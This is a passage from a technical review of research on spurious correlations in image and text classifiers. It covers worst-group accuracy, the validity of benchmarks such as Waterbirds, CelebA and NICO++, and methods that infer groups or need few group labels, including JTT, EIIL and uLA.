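When the researchers also used worst-class accuracy to choose the other settings, test worst-group accuracy averaged less than two points below what they got with validation group labels. Earlier work had found losses of more than 20 points when researchers had no group labels and selected by average accuracy.

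The rule probably works well because the worst groups often belong to a rare class. In CelebA, a model that predicts blond hair more readily does better on both blond women and blond men. Worst-class accuracy is much less sensitive to a problem that affects only blond men. They make up 6% of the blond people in the validation set, so a ten-point improvement for them raises the accuracy of the blond class by 0.6 points. This may be why the rule loses more on CelebA than on the other five datasets.

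In Waterbirds, the rule benefits indirectly from group labels. The validation set is balanced on the background, so half of its waterbirds appear on land. Balancing the data this way requires knowing that the background matters.

Worst-class accuracy can also miss hidden subgroups. In the invented example, it would be 94.6% for model A and 91.4% for model B, so selecting the model with the higher value would again lead to the wrong choice, model A.

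Another option is to replace the missing labels with inferred groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) measures worst-group accuracy on groups inferred by its own model and uses the score to decide how many rounds of splitting to keep. Splitting stops when the score falls below the best so far by more than 1.96 times the standard error for a group of that size. This margin allows for noisy scores in small groups, but the method still depends on the inferred groups separating the examples on which the model fails.

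### When a higher score shows real progress

If the labels are accurate and worst-group accuracy rises by much more than chance could produce, the model has improved on the labelled groups. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 41 points, which means the model classified about 74 more of the 180 blond men correctly. Noise and a few wrong labels cannot explain a change that large.

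A high enough score also guarantees something about hidden subgroups. In a group with accuracy A, a subgroup with share w must have an accuracy of at least

$$1-\frac{1-A}{w}$$

since its errors cannot exceed those of the whole group. If the group's accuracy is 95%, a subgroup that makes up half of it must have at least 90%, and one that makes up a tenth at least 50%. A subgroup that makes up a twentieth could have 0%. Balancing the test set on a suspected feature therefore makes the score much more informative about that feature.

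Another check is whether a gain in worst-group accuracy came with a loss of precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. CelebA's test set has 7,535 men without blond hair and 180 with it. A model with 90% accuracy on each group correctly labels 162 men as blond but mislabels about 750 others as blond, so only 18% of the men it labels blond are blond. Shrestha and colleagues also found that gains on blond people in CelebA came with losses on everyone else, which suggests that the methods had partly made the models more likely to predict blond hair.

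Gains are most convincing when they also appear in groups that the training labels did not record. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, for example, balancing on devices and disease helped the sex that the models had diagnosed less accurately, although the training groups left out sex. The gain could not have come directly from giving that sex more weight, so the models must have relied less on the devices.

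## Comparisons across benchmarks

If worst-group accuracy shows how well a training method copes with spurious correlations, a method that does well on one benchmark should usually do well on others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun tested this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), using scores that Yang and colleagues had published for SubpopBench, their large comparison of methods and datasets. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in different surroundings. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a form of last-layer retraining, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

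### How solid the disagreement is

Bell and colleagues rule out the explanation that scores on one benchmark were too close to perfect for the ranking of methods to mean much. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with similar standard deviations across methods of 6.2 and 5.8 points.

Noise is harder to rule out. NICO++ has 60 classes and six kinds of surroundings, so its 17,483 test images can form up to 360 groups, with about 49 images each on average. With so many groups, the lowest group accuracy may depend on very few images. In one set of Yang and colleagues' results, one method scored 25.0% on NICO++ in all three runs, and two others scored 33.3% in all three. These scores, one quarter and one third, would be expected if the worst group had only a handful of test images.

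In that set of results, where methods had no attribute labels for training or validation, DFR was the best method on both Waterbirds (89.0%) and NICO++ (38.0%), so the reversal does not occur in every setting.

DFR may also have had an advantage on Waterbirds. It usually retrains the last layer on validation data, and the Waterbirds validation data are balanced across backgrounds. The advantage would not carry over to a benchmark with less balanced validation data.

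Choosing settings adds more noise to these comparisons. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that validation scores overestimated test performance for all the corrected models. On a simple dataset of squares, the place in the network with the best validation score was still the best place to apply a correction, but on a version of CelebA it was not.

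Bell and colleagues also found disagreement in the published WILDS results. But Yang and colleagues say those results cover only four methods, too few for a reliable correlation.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three tests that a benchmark should pass before researchers use it to compare methods:

- Ordinary training fails on some group. They measure how much accuracy varies between groups after ordinary training.
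- Different methods get different scores. They measure how much worst-group accuracy varies between the 22 methods in their study.
- Similar benchmarks agree. They correlate the methods' scores on each pair of benchmarks and check whether the correlation falls as the benchmarks become less alike.

The third test requires a way to measure how alike two benchmarks are. A common choice is mutual information, which measures how strongly the class and the attribute are associated in the data. But if someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise, the mutual information between the labels would stay the same, although the model could no longer learn anything from the background. Bell and colleagues wanted a measure that also depends on how easily a model can learn the attribute and the class. They call it K:

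$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

X_worst and Y_worst are the inputs and true classes of the worst test group. M_ERM is a model trained in the ordinary way. M_RW is the same kind of model trained with each example weighted by N/N_{a,y}, where N is the size of the training set and N_{a,y} is the number of training examples that share that example's attribute value and class. K is high if reweighting makes the true classes in the worst group much more probable.

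If K were computed for a whole group, it would tend to grow with the size of the group, because the likelihood would be a product over all the examples. The published values are small, so they are probably averages per example. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, CelebA's K of 2.39 means that for a typical image in the worst group, the reweighted model gives the correct class about 11 times as much probability as the ordinary model does. The factor is about 3.7 for Waterbirds, 0.86 for MultiNLI and 0.63 for NICO++, so reweighting made the correct answers less probable in the last two.

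Bell and colleagues added two benchmarks of their own to the existing ones, both with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds uses urban and rural scenes as backgrounds, and Animals vs. Plants uses Asia or Europe as the attribute. A simple classifier could not distinguish the two regions better than chance, so a model should gain little from the correlation.

| Benchmark | K | Standard deviation of accuracy across groups, ordinary training | Tests failed |
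|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 points | none |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 points | none |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 points | none |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 points | none |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 points | none |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 points | none |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 points | agreement |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 points | none |
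| ImageNetBG (nine classes with typical backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 points | all three |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 points | agreement |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 points | none |

The cutoff for passing is partly a matter of judgment. ImageNetBG failed the second test with a standard deviation between methods of 2.2 points, while MetaShift and Animals vs. Plants passed with 3.0 points.

MultiNLI's failure on the third test is doubtful. Bell and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, and they caution in a footnote that K cannot be compared between the two models. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the study, and one pair of benchmarks is not enough to estimate a trend in agreement. The MultiNLI result must therefore include the comparisons with image benchmarks that they caution against. CivilComments' pass is doubtful for the same reason.

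### What a low K can mean

Bell and colleagues checked K by altering Waterbirds and CelebA. K rose in both datasets when they strengthened the correlation between attribute and class. In Waterbirds, it also rose when they added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Computing K with group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two versions.

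Flipping more of the attribute labels in Waterbirds lowered K. The pictures had not changed, so a model trained in the ordinary way would have relied on the background as much as before. K fell because it uses the group labels both to set the weights and to decide which test examples make up the worst group.

Bell and colleagues take a low K to mean that the spurious correlation does little to make the task harder. Their experiment with flipped labels suggests that a low K may also mean that the labels miss the feature the model uses, though this is an inference from their result rather than their own finding.

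This could happen with the chest X-rays in Alloula and colleagues' experiments. Reweighting those images by sex and disease changes nothing, so the two models in the formula would differ only by chance. K would be close to zero and the mutual information between sex and disease would be zero, even though the ordinary model relied heavily on pacemakers.

Something similar seems to have happened with ImageNetBG. The SubpopBench version has no background labels, so methods that need groups use the classes instead. Its 183,006 training images would make nine equal classes of 20,334, and if the classes are that size, reweighting them changes nothing. Yang and colleagues' results support this, since ordinary training and three reweighting methods all reached 76.8%. A K of −0.01 is therefore not evidence that models ignore these backgrounds. Zhao and colleagues found that random backgrounds made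 an ordinarily trained model much less accurate on the same nine classes.

The usual reading of a low K is better supported for Animals vs. Plants, because Bell and colleagues checked separately whether region was easy to detect, but they checked only region. If another feature, such as photographic style, predicted the class in both regions, K would not reveal it.

On MultiNLI, a low K may reflect the weakness of reweighting. Group DRO with the negation labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.6% in Bell and colleagues' experiments, while Yang and colleagues had measured 66.4% for ordinary training. The negation labels are clearly useful for MultiNLI, even though its K is below zero.

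A high K is ambiguous too. CheXpert, whose labelled attributes are race and sex, has nearly the same K as Waterbirds. But its classes are also very unequal in size, which reweighting by group partly corrects. Yang and colleagues withheld the attribute labels, so group DRO treated each class as a group, and it still raised CheXpert's worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, group DRO with the attribute labels reached 71.8%. Much of CheXpert's K therefore probably comes from the unequal classes, not from a correlation with race or sex.

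### Choosing a method for a new dataset

Bell and colleagues also looked for methods that work across many benchmarks. Four of the 22 methods had high median worst-group accuracy with little variation: group DRO, reweighting, resampling and classifier retraining (CRT), another form of last-layer retraining. All the methods had access to attribute labels, so the result applies to datasets that have such labels.

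The same four methods also did fairly well without attribute labels, when they could only balance the classes. Yang and colleagues found that the methods' worst-group accuracy averaged between 63.6% and 66.1% over twelve datasets, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training. DFR had the highest average, at 66.2%.

Bell and colleagues compared three rules for choosing a method to use on new data. The usual rule is to take the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. The second is to average only over benchmarks that pass the three tests, which favoured resampling. The third is to calculate K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and take the best method on that benchmark.

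The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the method selected under each rule. Bell and colleagues did not apply the third rule to CivilComments because they had no suitable benchmark to compare that dataset with.

| New dataset | Best on all benchmarks | Best on valid benchmarks | Best on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
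| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

The closest benchmark led to a better choice than resampling on five of the eight datasets, but its average was slightly lower (71.8% compared with 72.3%) because it lost almost eight points on MetaShift. The results support leaving out invalid benchmarks a little more than they support choosing by K.

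Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, was the main test on a real problem. Image models tend to do worse on the photographs from non-Western regions. Bell and colleagues used 42 kinds of object and grouped the images by region. The methods selected using the three rules differed by only 0.6 points, so this test gives little reason to prefer any one rule.

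NICO++ was the closest benchmark to Dollar Street, and the best method on NICO++ was focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model classifies poorly. It scored 37.78%, compared with 35.56% for resampling and 33.33% for group DRO. Differences of about 2.2 percentage points would arise if the worst-group accuracy in one of three runs rose from 33.3% to 40%, which could mean one more correctly classified image in a group of fifteen. The recommendation for Dollar Street may therefore have depended on a few images in NICO++.

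Dollar Street also has a low K, and Bell and colleagues question whether methods for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce the gap between regions. They may be right, but the labels record only the region, so the low K does not rule out a correlation with something else in the picture, such as the room or the furniture around an object.

These comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and mostly use ResNet-50 or BERT. Yang and colleagues found that image models pretrained on larger and more varied datasets had consistently higher worst-group accuracy, so K and the ranking of methods may differ for current models.

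### Gains by type of shift

Yang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks also disagree because a method may correct one type of difference between training and test data but not another. Besides spurious correlations and attribute imbalance, they distinguish class imbalance, where some classes are rare, and attribute generalisation, where the test data contain attribute values that never occur in training. They classified each dataset by its most pronounced type of difference, although many datasets have several.

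The last layer and the rest of the network were trained separately, one in the ordinary way and the other on balanced data, to see which part needs correcting. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy balancing added.

| Main type of shift | Balancing the last layer | Balancing the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlations | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
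| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

On datasets with spurious correlations, ordinary training seems to learn useful features, and most of the benefit comes from changing how the last layer combines them. This would explain why DFR and CRT did well on those datasets but helped little with the two types of shift other than spurious correlations and class imbalance. Weighting cannot supply examples of an attribute value that is missing from the training data.

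However, the classification depends on the labels. Yang and colleagues measure a spurious correlation by the mutual information between the class and the labelled attribute, so their measure omits correlations with unlabelled features, even strong ones.

Yang and colleagues' main comparison of methods also withheld the attribute labels, which may explain some of the lack of progress on attribute imbalance. On MultiNLI, one of the datasets in that category, no method scored above 66.8%, barely more than ordinary training achieved. In separate experiments that followed Yang and colleagues' procedure, Bell and colleagues gave group DRO labels showing which examples contained negation, and it did much better. The methods in the main comparison seem to have failed on MultiNLI largely because they lacked these labels.

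### Benchmarks that test on new domains

Other benchmarks label the source of the data instead of a suspected feature. In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on some domains, such as three hospitals, and test it on another. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a dataset meant to test models on both spurious correlations and unseen domains, points out that Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations but no unseen test domains. Most domain generalisation benchmarks have unseen test domains, but nobody built a particular spurious correlation into them.

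Special training methods have shown little advantage on these benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) compared fourteen algorithms on seven datasets and found that none beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than one point. Models that are more accurate on the training domains also tend to be more accurate on a new domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers concluded that spurious correlations seldom do much harm in practice.

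In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the datasets are at fault. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the test data. For example, if cows stand on grass in both the training and test photographs, a model that relies on grass loses no accuracy. They derive conditions under which a change of domain reveals reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

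Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still showed accuracy on the line. The datasets came from two collections, DomainBed and WILDS, according to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. When designing new benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events that naturally change a correlation, such as a pandemic.

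A domain label can therefore miss spurious correlations, just as a group label can. It records that two X-rays come from different hospitals, but not whether a chest drain or a scanner marking predicts the disease at both. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) argues that small changes between domains leave most correlations intact, while larger ones make more features misleading, so accuracy on new data can fall as accuracy on familiar data rises.

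### Failures hidden by the average

A new domain can contain some images on which a spurious feature helps and others on which it misleads. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a search for the misleading ones, called OODSelect, which needs no attribute labels. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the familiar domains and measure each model's accuracy there.
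2. Record which test examples from the new domain each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size S on which the models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse.
4. Check the result on models that the search did not use.

The search gives each test example j a value s_j between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\ \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{new}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

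The first term is the correlation across models between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the selected examples. The second term keeps the subset close to size S, and λ sets how strongly. The table shows the largest subsets for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Test examples from the new domain | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
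| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon (tumours), hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (objects in different art styles) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on all the test images and −0.60 on the selected ones. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets, so the smaller number of images does not explain the reversal. The effect also persisted when the search and the final check used different families of networks, although its strength changed.

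The search can enlarge a subset with images that every model classifies correctly, because adding them barely affects the correlation. The large shares, such as 77% of X-rays, are therefore not the shares of images on which better models do worse.

Wrong class labels could also produce a negative correlation. A more accurate model is less likely to agree with a wrong label, so it scores lower on mislabelled images. Salaudeen and colleagues checked the examples the models most often got wrong and found a correlation near zero, which they take as evidence that label noise and general difficulty are not the cause. But this check can miss wrong labels that weaker models often happen to match.

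The X-ray dataset had enough medical information to examine what the search had found. The selected images differed from the full set in patients' sex and race and in how often support devices were visible. Certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were also more common in the selected images, at 68% compared with 61% in the full set. These differences suggest which features to investigate, but Salaudeen and colleagues did not test the features' effects by changing them in an image. For datasets without such information, they asked AI models to describe the selected images, but the results were not reliable.

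The preprint says that accuracy on the line is "often" a result of averaging over different kinds of example, while the published conference abstract says that it "can be". The abstract's more cautious wording fits the evidence better because the subset found in PACS was small.

### Comparing methods on one known feature

The standard benchmarks are still useful. If the background labels in Waterbirds are mostly correct, researchers can use them to compare how well two methods reduce reliance on the background, even if the pictures contain other spurious features. A method that fails with an obvious, labelled feature is also a poor candidate for harder problems.

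Citybirds provides some evidence that such comparisons carry over to similar problems. Reweighting was the best method on Citybirds and reached 86.7% on Waterbirds, 0.3 points below the best method there. That method was LISA, which trains on blends of two examples, and it came within two points of the best score on Citybirds. Both benchmarks consist of birds pasted onto scenes, and their group sizes are identical, so these results are weaker evidence about photographs in which nobody controlled the background.

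Very different benchmarks can also disagree without either being flawed. A method may handle negation in a sentence better than gender in a photograph, or the reverse, and an average over both would hide the difference. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and colleagues advise against averaging results across datasets for this reason.

Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark because its binary gender labels reinforce views that can harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. This objection would apply even if every label matched the annotators' instructions and CelebA ranked methods perfectly.

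The ranking of training methods on one spurious feature may be reversed on another in the same images. On UrbanCars, group DRO with background labels did better than ordinary training on images with conflicting backgrounds, but worse on images with conflicting objects.

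## Tests of methods that need fewer group labels or none

A method that finds groups on its own could in principle reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature that nobody has labelled. Several methods try to do this, and others need group labels for only a small part of the data. Many of these methods raise worst-group accuracy on the standard benchmarks. But researchers usually tune and test them with the same labels that the methods are meant to replace, so the scores only measure how well they handle features that someone had already labelled.

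### Learning from a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT) briefly trains a first model in the ordinary way and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model, giving those examples more weight. If the first model classified every bird in Waterbirds by its background, its mistakes would be the 5% of images with an unusual background. JTT would find these images without using background labels, and counting each of them 19 times would give them half the total weight.

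The list of mistakes also includes images that were hard for the first model for other reasons, such as blurred photos of birds and images with the wrong class label, so JTT gives these more weight too.

Learning from Failure trains two networks at the same time. The first uses a loss designed for data with wrong labels, which reduces the influence of examples that don't fit the pattern the network has found. If the network relies on backgrounds, a gull in a forest has much the same effect as a mislabelled landbird, so the network tends to learn little from it. The method gives such examples more weight when it trains the second network.

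Jo and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for JTT of 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA. The corresponding accuracies are 62.6% and 47.7% for ordinary training, and 90.6% and 89.3% for group DRO with full labels. By these figures, JTT achieves at least three quarters of group DRO's improvement over ordinary training without using any group labels to train the model.

### Searching for groups

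Environment inference, used in the method EIIL, starts from a trained reference model and looks for a way to divide the data so that the same prediction is correct more often in one part than in another. Suppose the reference model calls every bird in front of water a waterbird. If the method puts aligned images in one part and conflicting images in the other, the prediction "waterbird" is always right in the first part and always wrong in the second. EIIL searches for the division that makes this difference largest, then trains a new model using the parts as groups.

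Clustering methods instead group images for which a trained network computes similar numbers. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) did this separately within each class, so that the class itself would not determine the clusters.

How well clustering works depends on the spurious feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used SpRAy, a technique that clusters heatmaps of the pixels that influenced a classifier. When the spurious feature was the brightness of a plain background, the clusters matched the true groups almost perfectly. In a version of CelebA where the boldness of a watermark predicted smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group "not smiling, bold watermark", but only six belonged there. When the feature was gender, the researchers found no usable clusters.

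Automatic clustering almost never produced good enough groups in that study. The researchers usually had to draw the boundaries by hand on a two-dimensional map of the images, and they knew which feature they were looking for.

### How much of the gain comes from tuning

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) compares methods that use group labels for training, for tuning on validation data, or for neither. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of these methods.

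| Method | Labels for training | Labels for tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | yes | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary training | no | yes | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| Learning from Failure | no | yes | 75.2% | 77.2% |
| JTT | no | yes | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Ordinary training | no | no | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| MaskTune | no | no | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| uLA | no | no | 86.1% | 86.5% |

Tuning with group labels raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by 14.1 points on Waterbirds and 30.6 points on CelebA. When both methods were tuned this way, JTT did no better than ordinary training on Waterbirds and 3.3 points better on CelebA. The figures come from several papers, so small differences mean little, but much of JTT's apparent gain over ordinary training seems to come from the labels used for tuning.

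A later comparison by Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, supports the same conclusion. They trained more than 5,000 models, tuned every method on validation data with group labels, and introduced two datasets with four classes each, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun.

| Method | Group labels for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
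|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| JTT | none | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| EIIL | none | 83.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| Spare | none | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| SSA | validation set | 85.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | validation set | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
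| Equal sampling | full | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | full | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| PDE | full | 90.3% | 91.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |

Spare also infers groups from a first model. SSA uses labelled validation data to infer the groups of the training data. PDE trains on a small set balanced by group and then expands it.

On CelebA, EIIL was only 0.2 points better than ordinary training. Inferring groups helped much more on the harder datasets, where tuning alone could not make ordinary training perform well. On SpuCoSun, JTT gained 26.5 points and EIIL gained 36.6.

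These gains show that the methods can find groups without group labels for the training data, but not what would happen if a feature were missing from the validation labels too. JTT's user must choose how long to train the first model, and Li and colleagues found in their UrbanCars experiments that this choice can determine which of two spurious features JTT corrects. A researcher with validation labels for both features can look for a good compromise, but if only one feature is labelled, the tuning favours it.

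### Tuning without labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues designed their own method, uLA, to avoid group labels in both training and tuning. It begins with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without class labels, for example by recognising two altered copies of the same picture. The method then works as follows:

1. Keep the network fixed and train one simple layer on top of it to predict the class. This first classifier is meant to rely on the spurious feature.
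2. Count how often each true class occurs with each of its answers.
3. Train a second network, starting from the self-supervised one, with a correction based on those counts.
4. Choose the settings by the second network's accuracy on validation groups, each of which combines a true class with an answer of the first classifier.

The correction changes the scores that the second network gives to the classes:

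$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y+\eta\,\log\hat p(y\mid \hat y_{\text{bias}}(x))\big)$$

Here h is the network's own score for class y, and η sets the strength of the correction. The last term is the logarithm of class y's share of the examples for which the first classifier predicts ŷ_bias.

For example, suppose 95% of the images that the first classifier classifies as "waterbird" are waterbirds. If η is 1, the correction adds −0.05 to the score for waterbird and −3.0 to the score for landbird. The second network gains little from learning the background, because the correction already supplies that information during training. It has to rely on features of the bird to classify a landbird on water correctly. The method drops the correction at test time.

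On CelebA, uLA came within 2.4 points of group DRO, though its results had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs. On Waterbirds, it was 5.3 points behind.

Step 4 depends on the first classifier making mistakes that reveal the spurious feature. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this on small photographs in which the type of image damage predicted the class. Across many settings, the correlation between the validation score and accuracy on balanced test data was 0.82, but it was 0.69 when they trained the first classifier in the ordinary supervised way. Such a classifier can fit every training image, and groups based on its answers then reveal little about the spurious feature.

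Some human knowledge may still have shaped the method. Tsirigotis and colleagues tuned models by the lowest group accuracy for Waterbirds and CelebA but by the average group accuracy for three other datasets, because they had found that the lowest works better when there are few classes. They probably learned this from benchmarks with known groups. The final scores also cover only background and gender, so they don't show whether uLA reduced reliance on anything else.

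### Combinations that are missing from training

Inferring groups cannot help if the training data contain no conflicting examples. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object. The task was to recognise the object's shape. Each shape appeared in only some of the six colours during training but in all of them at test time.

| Colours per shape in training | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
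|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test images with a familiar combination | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary training | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| Group DRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

The first three methods had accuracy close to the share of familiar combinations, as expected if they recognised those and failed on nearly all the others. Group DRO had correct colour labels but gained nothing, because it had no images of the missing combinations to upweight.

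Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's success here to its self-supervised pretraining. When they replaced the inferred groups with the true ones, accuracy rose a lot. The inferred groups must therefore have been poor, so finding groups doesn't explain the success.

### Features that a network learns slowly

Methods that infer groups usually rely on networks learning the spurious feature first. To test this assumption, Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun. The dataset's classes are types of scene, such as recreational or residential, and the spurious feature is an added object. In the "fast" version, the object in most recreational scenes is a golf ball. In the "slow" version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, so the network has to learn a more varied category.

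| Method | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| Spare | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Equal sampling | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| PDE | 66.0% | 67.6% |

On average, the three methods that infer groups scored 0.3 points below the three that use full labels in the fast version, and 6.4 points below them in the slow version. When a network learns the object slowly, its early predictions also depend on the scene, so its mistakes are less useful for identifying images with an unusual object. Joshi and colleagues confirmed that the methods put more of these images in the wrong groups in the slow version.

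EIIL, however, did not get worse. On the slow version, it was only 1.7 points behind PDE and slightly ahead of group DRO, although Joshi and colleagues describe it as far behind methods with group labels. Slow features therefore weaken some of these methods but not all of them. The test set has about 250 images per group, so differences of one or two points are not reliable.

The finding matters for annotation because human labels may miss the same features. People can easily think of a single repeated object or a plain background, but a varied category, such as medical devices of different shapes, may be harder for an annotator to define and for a network to learn early.

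### More groups

Joshi and colleagues also report that all methods perform worse as the number of groups grows. Averaged over the methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points on the datasets with four groups, nearly 10 points with eight, and 18 points with sixteen.

This weakness is not specific to inferred groups. Between the same two sets of three methods, worst-group accuracy was lower with inferred groups by 7.4 points on CelebA, which has four groups, and by 6.4 points on SpuCoSun, which has sixteen. PDE, which uses full group labels, had a gap between average and worst-group accuracy of at most 2.1 points with four groups and 10.1 points with sixteen.

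Part of the trend probably comes from taking the lowest of a larger number of group scores. Training also becomes harder with more groups. On SpuCoSun, group DRO gave very different weights to rare groups of the same class and size. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, the datasets also differ in their classes and in the difficulty of their features, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the number of groups.

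### Labelling a small part of the data

Last-layer retraining can work with far fewer group labels. On Waterbirds, Joshi and colleagues retrained the last layer using the 1,199 labelled validation images and reached 90.6%, 4.9 points above group DRO with labels for all the training images. On CelebA, retraining with 19,867 labelled images reached 89.1%, almost the same as group DRO's 89.4% with 162,770 labelled images.

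Another option is to train a classifier on the small labelled set and use it to predict the missing group labels. *BARACK* (2022) derives a guarantee for this approach. With high probability, the worst-group loss of the resulting model exceeds the best possible one by at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right)$$

where r is the rate at which the predicted groups are wrong, n is the number of training examples, and q can be read as the share of the smallest group. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. On Waterbirds, q is about 0.012, so a group classifier that is wrong on just 1% of images already makes the first term 0.85. The bound then guarantees very little, for the same reason that a few wrong labels can fill a rare group with common examples.

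Both approaches reduce the amount of labelling needed for an attribute, but someone still has to choose the attribute. Background labels don't record which objects appear in an image, whether the labelled set is small or large. In Li and colleagues' experiments with UrbanCars, last-layer retraining with labels for one feature did worse than ordinary training when only the other feature was misleading.

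### Allowing for differences within a group

Jo and colleagues keep the human groups but no longer treat the training examples in each group as representative. Their method, a form of hierarchical ambiguity set, lets the contents of each group change as well as the mixture of groups:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_g \beta_g Q_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_g\beta_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

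P_g is the distribution of the training examples in group g, Q_g is a changed version of it, and n_g is the size of the group. W_∞ measures the furthest that any example has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is between the numbers the network computes just before its last layer, and examples cannot change class.

Smaller groups can change more. On Waterbirds, the limit for the 56 waterbirds on land is nearly eight times the limit for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

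During training, the method shifts each example's internal numbers one step, within the limit, in the direction that increases the loss. It then updates the group weights and the network as group DRO does, but with this higher loss.

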